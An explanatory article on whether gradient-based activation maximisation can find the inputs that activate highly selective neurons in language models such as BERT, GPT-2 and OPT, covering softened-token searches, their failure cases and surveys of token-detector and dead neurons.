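# Highly Selective Neurons and Whether Gradient-Based Search Can Find What Activates Them

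## Neurons, selectivity and the search for activating inputs

A neural network computes its output through layers of units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. A highly selective neuron is strongly active on only a very small share of possible inputs, such as a single word or phrase. Researchers who want to understand a network often start by asking what activates a given neuron. For networks that process images, a method that works well is to start with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjust its pixels along the gradient, the direction that raises the neuron's activation fastest. This method is less reliable on text. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried it on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and reported mixed results in *What does BERT dream of?* One explanation they offered was that some neurons are so specialised on particular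 words that following gradients will not lead to those words.

### From a sentence to an activation

Before a language model processes the sentence "The primary school closed early.", a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The five words in this sentence are all common, so each becomes one token, and the full stop becomes another. The model therefore receives six ID numbers, one for each token.

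A token can also be written as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,257 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position given by the token's ID. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, a learned table with one row per token. Because of the zeros, the result is just the token's own row, which is called its embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together.

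*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps as a series of additions to a running vector at each position. An attention block adds information from other positions, so the vector at "school" comes to include the information that "primary" came before it. A feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each position separately.

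The neurons at issue sit in these MLP blocks. Each has a list of weights w, as long as the incoming vector x, and one further number b, the bias. It computes a weighted sum, the pre-activation, and passes this through a nonlinear function σ to get the activation:

z = w · x + b, then a = σ(z)

The original Transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) used ReLU, max(0, z), which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron has pre-activations of −3 at "The", 4 at "primary" and −1 at "school", its ReLU activations are 0, 4 and 0. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) gives GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, as the typical choice in language models. Some newer models also multiply each activation by a second weighted sum of the same input, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*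 (2025) describes for Llama 3.2. An MLP layer commonly has about four times as many neurons as x has entries; the original Transformer had 2,048 neurons for a vector of 512 entries.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared random samples of units from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. The alternative units in that comparison came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the vectors inside the first. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two steps:

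a(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first step turns x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds an approximation of x from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent. Like a neuron's activation, a latent is computed with a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, so a method that searches for inputs that activate a neuron can also be used on a latent. One latent that Arad and colleagues examined, in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2, is strongly active on tokens such as "primary". In the example sentence, it should be active at the second token and inactive at the first.

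### What selectivity is, and what it is not

Neuroscientists were measuring selectivity long before language models existed. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the practice, the researcher takes one component and maps which inputs it responds to more strongly than the rest. For a continuous feature, such as the angle of a line, the map is a curve of response against angle, called a tuning curve.

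A neuron in a language model is highly selective if only a small share of possible inputs activate it above a chosen threshold, perhaps half its maximum. Possible inputs are all those the model could receive, a far larger set than the texts people write. The share is easy to measure at a single position by replacing "primary" in the example with each of the 50,257 tokens and recording the activation. If only three tokens produce activations above the threshold, the neuron is highly selective, at least in that context.

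Selectivity differs from rarity in a corpus. The usual measure of rarity is what Ferrando and colleagues call feature density, the proportion of tokens in a dataset on which a latent is non-zero. A neuron active only on "the" is about as selective as a neuron can be, yet it would be active on roughly one word in twenty in English prose. A neuron active on all 3,000 tokens of a foreign script is less selective, since it responds to 6 per cent of the vocabulary, but it would hardly ever be active on English text.

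Even careful measures can mix the two. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron's "token entropy" by computing its average activation for each token d, rescaling these averages into shares p_d that sum to one, and taking H = −Σ p_d log p_d. H is zero if all the activation falls on one token and equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size if the activation is spread evenly. This is closer to selectivity than density is. As printed, however, the formula for each token's average divides by the length of the whole corpus instead of the number of times that token occurs, so common tokens weigh more. A neuron that is equally active on "the" and "aardvark", and on no other token, would score almost as if it were active only on "the".

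Selectivity is also different from responding to a single concept. Takahashi and colleagues measure the latter separately with "semantic entropy", which depends on how similar the embeddings of a neuron's preferred tokens are. A neuron active on any expression of praise responds to a single concept, but it isn't very selective because an enormous number of inputs activate it. A neuron active only on "primary", "Tuesday" and the semicolon is highly selective, yet those inputs share no recognizable concept. Interpretability researchers call a unit like this, which responds to several unrelated features, polysemantic. The "grandmother neuron" of neuroscience, a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother, is selective and has a single concept, which may be why people confuse the two properties.

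Importance to the network's output is a third property, and here the evidence comes mostly from older work on images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by comparing μ_max, its mean activity on its favourite class of image, with μ_−max, its mean activity on all other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

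The score runs from 0, for a unit equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one. This measure is coarse, since one class can contain thousands of images. The team then silenced units one at a time and measured the damage. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the more selective units mattered less, if anything. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428.

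Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit selective for beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15. The two findings are compatible because removing a selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few kinds of input while barely changing the average.

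In language models, what activates a unit can differ widely from what the unit does. Arad and colleagues gave the "primary" latent an input score of 0.82, which means that the tokens that activate it largely match the words its decoder weights point towards. Its output score, which reflects how likely those same words become when the researchers amplify the latent, was 0.000005. Under strong amplification, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 showed the reverse, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Latents rarely scored high on both measures. A search for activating inputs therefore gives only half of an account of a neuron, and finding the token that most strongly activates a neuron does not establish that the neuron matters.

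### Two ways to learn what activates a neuron

The simpler method is corpus search, which runs the model over a large body of text and keeps the passages that activate the neuron most. It needs no gradients and returns only real text, but it doesn't show which part of a passage activates the neuron. If the top twenty passages all contain "primary school", the neuron might respond to "primary", to the pair of words, or to writing about education, and someone has to try "primary election" to find out. Ferrando and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that top passages can create an "interpretability illusion", because the same neuron may appear to respond to something else at a different range of activation.

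For highly selective neurons, poor coverage is a worse problem. If the phrase that activates a neuron appears on average once in ten billion tokens, a search through one billion tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. The neuron then looks dead, meaning it was never active on the data examined.

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, avoids this dependence on a corpus by constructing an input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the method to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The network's weights stay fixed and the input x changes. The gradient ∂a/∂x contains, for every number in the input, the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly. Gradient ascent moves the input a small distance η in that direction and repeats:

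x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Because the procedure changes the input and measures the effect, it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Its weaknesses differ from those of corpus search. Zhu and Cangelosi note that it can be expected to reach only a local maximum, where every small change to the input lowers the activation, although a very different input may activate the neuron more strongly. Without some constraint to keep images natural, it also tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but that a person can't recognize as anything.

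When activation maximisation ends on a low value, either the neuron has no input that activates it strongly or the search missed it. Searching a corpus can sometimes confirm the second explanation. If an ordinary sentence produces an activation of 8 and the constructed input reaches only 5, activation maximisation missed a stronger input. If the corpus contains no such sentence, both explanations remain possible.

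### Why gradients suit pixels better than tokens

A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121 and the result is still an image, and thousands of such steps can turn noise into a picture of a dog. Tokens can't be changed gradually like this. Their ID numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 4,001 is no more like token 4,000 than any other token is. One-hot vectors don't help, because any two different ones are exactly √2 apart, which makes every other token equally far from "primary". Bäuerle and Wexler give the example that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but no series of intermediate words leads from "green" to "red".

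Embeddings vary continuously, so a researcher can follow the gradient with respect to an embedding. But the 50,257 token embeddings are isolated points in a space of 768 dimensions, and almost every other point in that space belongs to no token. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes moving the embedding and then replacing it with the nearest real word. After a small move, the nearest word is likely to be the original one, and after a large move it may not activate the neuron as the point found by the search did.

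Two less crude approaches have become common. One feeds the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings and gradually forces the mixture to become a single token. The other uses only real tokens, shortlisting promising swaps with the gradient and then running the model on each to see which ones work. Both approaches depend on the gradient at one input carrying some information about a token that may be far away, which looks most doubtful for a neuron that activates on a single token.

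Without gradients, the alternative is to test every possible prompt, which quickly becomes infeasible as prompts get longer. The figures below assume GPT-2's vocabulary and a machine that tests a million prompts a second.

| Tokens to choose | Possible prompts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | a twentieth of a second |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 127 trillion | 4 years |
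| 10 | about 10⁴⁷ | about 3 × 10³³ years |

For one position, it is always possible to find the best token and check whether a gradient method missed it, but no such check exists for a phrase of ten tokens. The size of the search space alone does not explain the difficulty. The number of possible 224 by 224 colour images has more than 362,000 digits, yet gradient ascent works well enough on images because almost any image has neighbours that activate the neuron slightly more.

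Bäuerle and Wexler's suggestion thus raises two questions. The first is whether trained language models contain highly selective neurons. The simplest example is a token detector, which is active if and only if the current token is one of a few. The second is whether selectivity itself defeats gradient-based search, or whether the failures come from the discreteness of text and the particular ways researchers have tried to get around it. Finding highly selective neurons would not answer the second question. A neuron that responds to one token in 50,257 could still be easy to search if the gradient at other tokens happened to point towards that token, and a search could get stuck on a neuron with thousands of good inputs.

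## Gradient ascent through softened text inputs

The methods for applying gradient ascent to text differ mainly in how early they push the input back towards the vocabulary.

### From free embeddings to mixtures of tokens

The simplest method searches over continuous embeddings and chooses a real token only at the end. Let e be the embedding at one position and f(e) the activation of the chosen neuron, with the model's weights and the rest of the sentence fixed. The search moves e along the gradient ∇f(e) until the activation stops rising, then returns the token whose embedding is nearest to e. This last step is often called snapping.

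Nothing keeps e near a real token during optimisation. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimised embeddings in a network with 1,024 numbers per embedding and found that their average cosine similarity to the nearest real embedding was only 0.24. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

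The online article *Language Model Features* questions this reading because cosines tend to shrink as vectors gain dimensions. The objection has some force, since a random direction in 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with the nearest of 50,000 randomly placed words. But the method did badly in the article's own test, which ran every token in the vocabulary through the smallest GPT-2 as a one-token input, taking about two seconds. For four units in the output of the first block, the most activating tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", while gradient descent on the embedding returned "for", "im", "G" and "$". All four answers were wrong, though four units are a tiny sample.

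A softened input keeps a link to the vocabulary. The search no longer moves e freely but builds it as a weighted mixture of token embeddings:

e = Σ_v p_v e_v

Here e_v is the embedding of token v and p_v is its weight. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is a real token. Poerner and colleagues first let the weights take any value, and some became very large or negative, unlike anything the network had received in training. The usual remedy is to give each token a score s_v and compute the weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

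p_v = exp(s_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u / τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 10 gives nearly equal weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.2 the first token's weight is more than 0.99. A plain softmax keeps τ at 1, so the search can end on a mixture of hundreds of tokens. Annealing starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it until almost all the weight is on one token.

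The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to this. Two groups published it independently in the same month: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Write π_v for the plain softmax weights. At each step, the method draws a number u_v between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it to g_v = −log(−log u_v), and computes

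p_v = exp((log π_v + g_v) / τ) / Σ_u exp((log π_u + g_u) / τ)

With this form of noise, token v receives the largest weight with probability exactly π_v at any temperature. At a low temperature, each draw is close to a single token, so the search tries tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. At a high temperature, each draw is a blend of tokens.

Jang and colleagues describe the choice of temperature as a trade-off. Low temperatures produce inputs that resemble real tokens but gradients that vary greatly from draw to draw, while high temperatures produce steadier gradients but inputs that resemble no token. They recommend starting at a high temperature and annealing to a small value above zero. They also propose a "straight-through" variant, which feeds the network only the token with the largest weight but computes the gradient as if the network had received the mixture. The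 activations then always come from real tokens, but the gradient is for a slightly different input.

### Success on a caption network

Poerner and colleagues compared these methods on Imaginet, a small network for image captions with two GRUs, which are networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. One GRU predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes. The team trained them on 566,435 captions, then searched for five-word inputs that would activate 160 randomly chosen neurons in the projection layer, which produces the predictions. In the GRUs' hidden layers, the team maximised the average activation of groups of neurons, because single neurons were too easy a target: their activations quickly reach a maximum.

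Snapped embeddings, unrestricted weights and the plain softmax all did worse than corpus search. Gumbel-softmax with annealing did better than corpus search in both GRUs and both layers (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons). For one neuron, the caption phrase with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. The constructed input, a list of words that included "calzone" and "pizzas", reached 64.46. Dividing the constructed input's activation by the highest activation found by corpus search gives an activation ratio of 1.33. The seven examples that the paper prints have ratios between 1.16 and 1.43.

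The constructed inputs also corrected some impressions from the corpus. The neuron that predicts the word "race" appeared to respond to horse racing, since the caption phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse". Gumbel-softmax found an input with both horse and motorcycle words, which raised the activation from 9.45 to 13.32. Few captions mention both, so corpus search was unlikely to find the combination.

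These results show that annealed mixtures can work on text, but they are weak evidence about highly selective neurons. The pizza neuron responds to many food words, and each one raises the activation a little, so a search can make progress one word at a time. The "race" neuron makes a specific prediction, but many different words make that prediction more likely. The tests also compare averages over neurons, and an average can rise even if the search fails badly on a few.

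### Failure on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler used the same approach on BERT, a much larger network. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. They held fixed the special markers at the start and end of BERT's input, because the search failed completely when those could change too. They let the search change anything from one word to the whole sentence between the markers.

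Bäuerle and Wexler started from top-ten sentences but could not consistently get back to the activation they had started with. In the successful run they illustrate, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, a gain of 31 per cent, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. For other neurons, no run produced a strongly activating sentence. They describe the results as unpredictable and do not report how many neurons they tried or what share of runs succeeded.

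The search probably ended below its starting activation because it was optimizing a mixture of tokens rather than a real sentence. At a high temperature, the starting sentence becomes a blend of many tokens at each position, and the search raises the activation of that blend. It need not return to the original words when the temperature falls. Bäuerle and Wexler therefore plotted two curves, one for the mixture and one for the sentence formed by taking the highest-weighted token at each position. Early in the run, the mixture's activation was well above the sentence's, and the two met only as the temperature fell. A search that stored the best real sentence found so far, including the first, could not have finished below its start, although it might not have improved on it either.

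Bäuerle and Wexler then made the task easier by letting the search change only one word. It succeeded more often, but still not always. These failures are the most informative, since testing every word in the vocabulary in that position gives the right answer. The researchers considered two possible explanations and examined one example for each.

### The "hands" case and the annealing explanation

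In one run with a single free word, Bäuerle and Wexler looked at the weights partway through annealing and found that "hands" had a very low weight. As the temperature fell, the search ruled out tokens until only the word endings "-pile", "-gas" and "-gles" remained, none of which activated the neuron strongly. Testing the whole vocabulary in that position showed that "hands" was the most activating token and that none of the heavily weighted tokens was among the top ones.

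Their explanation was that annealing can discard a token that would activate the neuron strongly by itself, because the token contributes little to the mixture. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the activation is

f(e) = 5 − |e|²

where |e|² is the squared distance from the origin. The tokens are P = (2, 0), Q = (−2, 0) and H = (0, 1). H is the best token, with an activation of 4, and P and Q each score 1. But P and Q lie on opposite sides of the origin, so an equal mixture of the two lands exactly on the peak.

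| Weight on P | Weight on Q | Weight on H | Mixture | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (0, 0.33) | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.4, 0) | 4.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | (1.6, 0) | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |

The search adjusts the scores, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the activation changes with each one:

∂f/∂s_v = (p_v / τ) ∇f(e) · (e_v − e)

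The part after the bracket is the rate at which the activation would rise if the mixture moved straight towards token v. With equal weights, the mixture is at (0, 1/3) and the gradient there is (0, −2/3). Moving towards H changes the activation at a rate of −4/9, and moving towards P or Q changes it at a rate of +2/9. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score of the best token and raises the scores of the two worst. It continues until H has almost no weight and the mixture scores 5.

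Annealing then forces a choice between P and Q. If P is slightly ahead, lowering the temperature magnifies its lead. If the scores stay the same, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 become about 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. The activation drops from 4.84 to about 1.3. Further ascent steps may push the weights back towards equality for a while, but the search must end on one token, which gives an activation of 1.

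By then, moving from a mixture close to P towards H would raise the activation at a rate of about 8, but the formula multiplies this rate by H's own weight. If that weight was one in a million at a temperature of 1, it is around 10⁻⁵⁷ at a temperature of 0.1, so the score of H hardly moves. This matches Bäuerle and Wexler's observation that the search could not swap back to "hands". *ShortListing Model* (2025), a paper on generating discrete data, derives the same dependence on a token's own weight and identifies it as a cause of stalled training.

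The invented neuron is not selective. Its activation has a single smooth peak, so any token near H would also score well. Annealing can therefore discard the best token even when the neuron is broadly tuned. The same problem arises outside language models. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) warns that a fractional solution can score highly without corresponding to any good whole-number solution.

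A false peak like this requires some nonlinear processing between the embedding and the neuron. If a ReLU neuron computed its weighted sum directly from the embedding, the pre-activation of a mixture would be the average of the tokens' own pre-activations, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Every neuron in BERT comes after at least one normalisation step and one attention block, so there is always some nonlinear processing before it.

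In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fed three recent 32-billion-parameter language models weighted blends of likely next tokens during reasoning tasks. Across nearly a million steps from one of the models, the prediction after a blend was almost the same as the prediction after its heaviest token alone. When two tokens were blended 60/40, traces of both grew over the first two or three layers, and then the lighter token's trace faded. If BERT behaves similarly, a mixture would give deep neurons little information about a token with a small weight, even one that would activate them strongly by itself. This is only a plausible extension, because Wu and colleagues did not examine single neurons or gradients.

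The noise in Gumbel-softmax offers some protection against false peaks. At a low temperature, each noisy draw in the invented example is nearly P, nearly Q or nearly H, with activations close to 1, 1 and 4. Over many draws, ascent would on average raise the weight of H. Maddison and colleagues similarly advise choosing a temperature at which the random weights do not cluster around one particular mixture. But BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a search that began with equal weights would draw "hands" as the heaviest token only once in 30,522 steps on average. It's also unclear whether the BERT runs included the noise, since Bäuerle and Wexler's explanation of the trick describes the softmax and the temperature but not the noise.

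A slower or cooler schedule might have kept "hands". Jang and colleagues found that a variety of schedules worked well, while *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports severe damage from lowering the temperature too quickly. Both results come from training networks, not from searching for the input of a fixed one, and neither shows which schedule suits a choice among 30,522 tokens. The schedule hardly matters when only one word is free, because it is feasible to test every token in that position. Maddison and colleagues note that computing over all the discrete options, when feasible, is always better than using a relaxation.

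### The "for" case and the narrow-tuning explanation

The second explanation, suggested by Bäuerle and Wexler, is that a neuron might be so specialised that one token activates it strongly while that token's neighbours in embedding space do not. Gradient ascent would then have no slope to follow until it was very close to that token.

Their example is a neuron that the word "for" activates strongly in a particular sentence. They replaced "for" with each of the tokens whose embeddings are closest to it and ran the resulting sentences through BERT. None of these tokens activated the neuron nearly as much, and none would have been among the thirty most activating tokens for that position. They took this as a possible sign that some neurons are too specialised for gradient ascent.

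If "for" was in the top thirty and none of its listed neighbours were, at least 29 tokens from elsewhere in the vocabulary activated the neuron more than those neighbours did. The neuron may therefore respond to a scattered set of tokens rather than to "for" alone, and the article does not give enough activations to tell how steeply they fell off. The case shows that similar tokens need not produce similar activations, but Bäuerle and Wexler do not report that a search for what activates this neuron missed "for".

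Closeness in embedding space also matters less for a softened input than for a free embedding, because a mixture doesn't have to pass through the neighbours of "for" to reach it. By the formula for ∂f/∂s_v, the score of "for" rises whenever the activation increases at the start of the straight line from the current mixture to "for", however long that line is. Narrow tuning would defeat the search if it made the activation flat or falling there, but the neighbours of "for" are all at the other end of the line.

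Each explanation has one published example, but the examples don't distinguish between them. The "hands" run also fits narrow tuning. If a small amount of "hands" in the mixture had no effect on the neuron, there would have been no gradient toward the word, and it would have lost weight to tokens that raised the activation slightly. Telling which happened would require the neuron's activations along the line from the mixture to "hands" at the time the word's weight was falling. Bäuerle and Wexler published the weights and the final ranking of tokens, but not those activations.

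### Recovering a sentence from a whole layer

Bäuerle and Wexler also checked whether their method itself was flawed. They fed a sentence into BERT and stored the activations of an entire layer. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and optimized the input to bring that layer's activations as close as possible to the stored ones. This worked comparatively well, which they took as evidence that the approach had no major conceptual flaw.

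Early layers were easier to match than later ones. Commas and words such as "for" and "and" were among the first to disappear, and at some layers the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". The test used the same sentence at every layer, so this result also rests on a single example.

Matching a layer is easier than maximising a neuron. The original sentence is a guaranteed perfect solution, and the search has hundreds of numbers per position to guide it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the hidden activations in GPT-style models determine the input text exactly, and they built an algorithm that recovers it. A single neuron's activation doesn't determine the input, since many inputs can produce the same value. A mixture that raises one neuron by accident would also disturb hundreds of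 others, and the layer-matching objective penalises that.

Snapping can fail even under these favourable conditions. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradient descent on free embeddings to recover ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2. After searching for each token, they tested nearby real tokens until one reproduced the stored activations. They recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. Since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, much of the improvement probably comes from testing more real tokens rather than from a better gradient search. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, which tries a real token at every step, recovered all the prompts in the same comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

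At some positions, the free embedding matched the stored activations almost perfectly but was still mapped to the wrong token. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions. "For" is one of these words, which is another reason not to treat Bäuerle and Wexler's single example as typical.

### Inputs that no token can match

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, also studied BERT but did not use annealing. They argued that forcing the input to become a word biases the result, because the input that activates a neuron most strongly might lie between words or far from all of them. Their method, feature textualization, gives every token in the vocabulary an unrestricted weight, runs 5,000 steps of gradient ascent, and compares the resulting embedding with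 those of real words. They applied it to 924 units, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers, with a single free position between the start and end markers. Each unit is an output of a feed-forward block and sums the contributions of many neurons in the sense used here.

The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The team also tested every word in the vocabulary, and the best word for each unit averaged only 1.28, about 3 per cent as much. The optimised inputs were only about 1.3 times as long as the embeddings of the best words, so vector length doesn't explain the gap. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, slightly less than the roughly 0.15 expected for a random direction if BERT's 30,522 embeddings also pointed in random directions, though real embeddings are less evenly spread. For 99.7 per cent of the units, snapping to the nearest word did not give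 the most activating one.

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that describing a neuron by its best word misses nearly everything it can respond to. The first conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the gap. A unit with an activation of 1.28 for "hands" and 0 for every other word would be a perfect token detector, yet an artificial vector might still drive it to 42. Measuring selectivity requires comparing the best word with the other words, and the published averages include only the best. On the second conclusion, BERT receives only real tokens in normal use, so most of a unit's theoretical range may never matter. The team itself raises the possibility that the optimised vectors are adversarial inputs, points in an unused part of the space that happen to produce large activations.

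Their results improved when they maximised many units together. For each of 100 words, they selected the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's maximum over the vocabulary, and searched for an input that raised the group's average activation. With 10 units, the word nearest the resulting input was never the intended one. With 250 units, it was the intended word 67 per cent of the time. The test is somewhat circular, as they acknowledge, because they selected the units by their response to the word, but the pattern agrees with the reconstruction experiments. The more units the objective includes, the harder it is for a meaningless vector to strongly activate them all.

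Feature textualization also points to a cause of failure that neither of Bäuerle and Wexler's explanations covers. Its search has no temperature to lower, so annealing could not have discarded the best word. Narrow tuning isn't required either, because the search easily raised the activation. It reached values that no word can produce, at points in embedding space where the nearest word is uninformative about the neuron. An annealed mixture is less prone to this problem because its weights are positive and sum to one, which keeps it among the real embeddings, but the mixture of P and Q in the invented example is a mild case of the problem.

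Later researchers mostly abandoned softened inputs for this task. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) judged that Gumbel-softmax had failed on BERT and had moderate success on smaller models, and they searched over real tokens instead. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) also searched over real tokens, and still described feature visualisation for language models as underexplored.

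## Surveys of how many neurons respond to very few inputs

Bäuerle and Wexler's second explanation assumes that language models contain neurons tuned to one or a few tokens, and their evidence was a single neuron and the word "for". In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted such neurons across the OPT family of models, which Meta released in 2022 in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models use ReLU, which makes counting easy because inactive neurons output exactly zero.

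### Token detectors in the OPT models

The team ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, mathematics problems and code through the models and recorded when each neuron was active. They classed a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations. This still had to be true after they excluded any token that activated the neuron less than 95 per cent of the times it appeared.

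Suppose a neuron was active 1,000 times, 970 of them on "school". It would pass if "school" appeared 1,000 times in the text. It would fail if "school" appeared 2,000 times, because the context must then also affect whether the neuron is active.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about one in 440 of its neurons (64 layers of 36,864). Most respond to variants of a single word. One in layer 10 is active on "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool", and others respond to forms of "title" or "weather". Successive layers mostly detect different tokens, so the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Smaller models have fewer detectors, and the pattern was similar for pairs and triples of tokens.

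These neurons are in the first half of the network, which is also where Voita and colleagues concentrated their analysis. The researchers suggest that early layers process word-level patterns, which are few enough that some can have their own neurons in a large model, while the meanings represented in later layers are too numerous for that.

The three conditions weight tokens by how often they occur in text. A neuron that responds to "school" and to 2,000 very rare tokens (4 per cent of the vocabulary) would meet them if the rare tokens made up less than 5 per cent of its activations. The count of 5,351 may therefore include some neurons that are less selective than they appear, and only an exhaustive sweep would identify them.

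Whether a neuron activates can also depend on position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons that were active only at the first few positions, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons divide the full range of positions between them. A search that varies the tokens at one fixed position could miss what activates such a neuron.

### Dead neurons and very rare triggers

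To look for dead neurons, the team enlarged the sample to more than 20 million tokens, adding court opinions, parliamentary proceedings and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 per cent of the neurons were never active. The dead neurons were again in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most of them also had the least frequently active remaining neurons.

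Voita and colleagues left open whether these neurons can never be active or whether they respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. The sample does limit how often they can be active. Suppose a neuron is active on a share p of all tokens, and treat the tokens as independent draws. The chance that N tokens produce no activation is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a neuron is active on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it stays at zero across N tokens falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. For N = 20 million, p is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so at 95 per cent confidence, a neuron that stayed at zero throughout is active on fewer than one token in 6.7 million. Such a neuron could still respond to a quite ordinary phrase, since 6.7 million tokens is roughly the length of fifty novels.

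Real tokens are not independent, since an article that names a rare mineral once will probably name it again. Suppose the sample consists of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a document that activates the neuron at all does so ten times. Applying the same calculation to documents gives a limit of 1.5 documents in 10,000. That allows 15 activations per 10 million tokens, ten times as many as before.

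The limit also applies only to the kinds of text in the sample, and the sample covers a tiny part of what the model could receive. Twenty million tokens contain at most 20 million different pairs of neighbouring tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2.5 billion pairs that OPT's vocabulary allows.

The weights alone could show that some neurons never activate. In most OPT models, a normalisation step before each MLP limits the length of the incoming vector x. If L is the greatest possible length, the pre-activation w · x + b cannot exceed |w|L + b. If this bound is negative, no text can activate the neuron. A positive bound does not show that text can activate it, because real text may never produce the vector that reaches the bound.

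More text would help with the rest. A neuron that activates on one token in 20 million has a 37 per cent chance of staying at zero through 20 million tokens, but less than a 1 per cent chance through 100 million. If many dead neurons activate about this rarely, the number of dead neurons should fall quickly as the sample grows.

Many dead neurons may be failures of training. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative on all the training text, no gradient reaches its weights, and its output can stay at zero. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalisation at a different point than the other OPT models do, has no dead neurons. Rare phrases are equally rare for all of these models, so they can't easily explain the difference.

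*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reports a training failure of this kind in models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Muon can keep giving some neurons tiny updates, so they never contribute much. Evening out the updates eliminated these dead neurons in the team's own test models.

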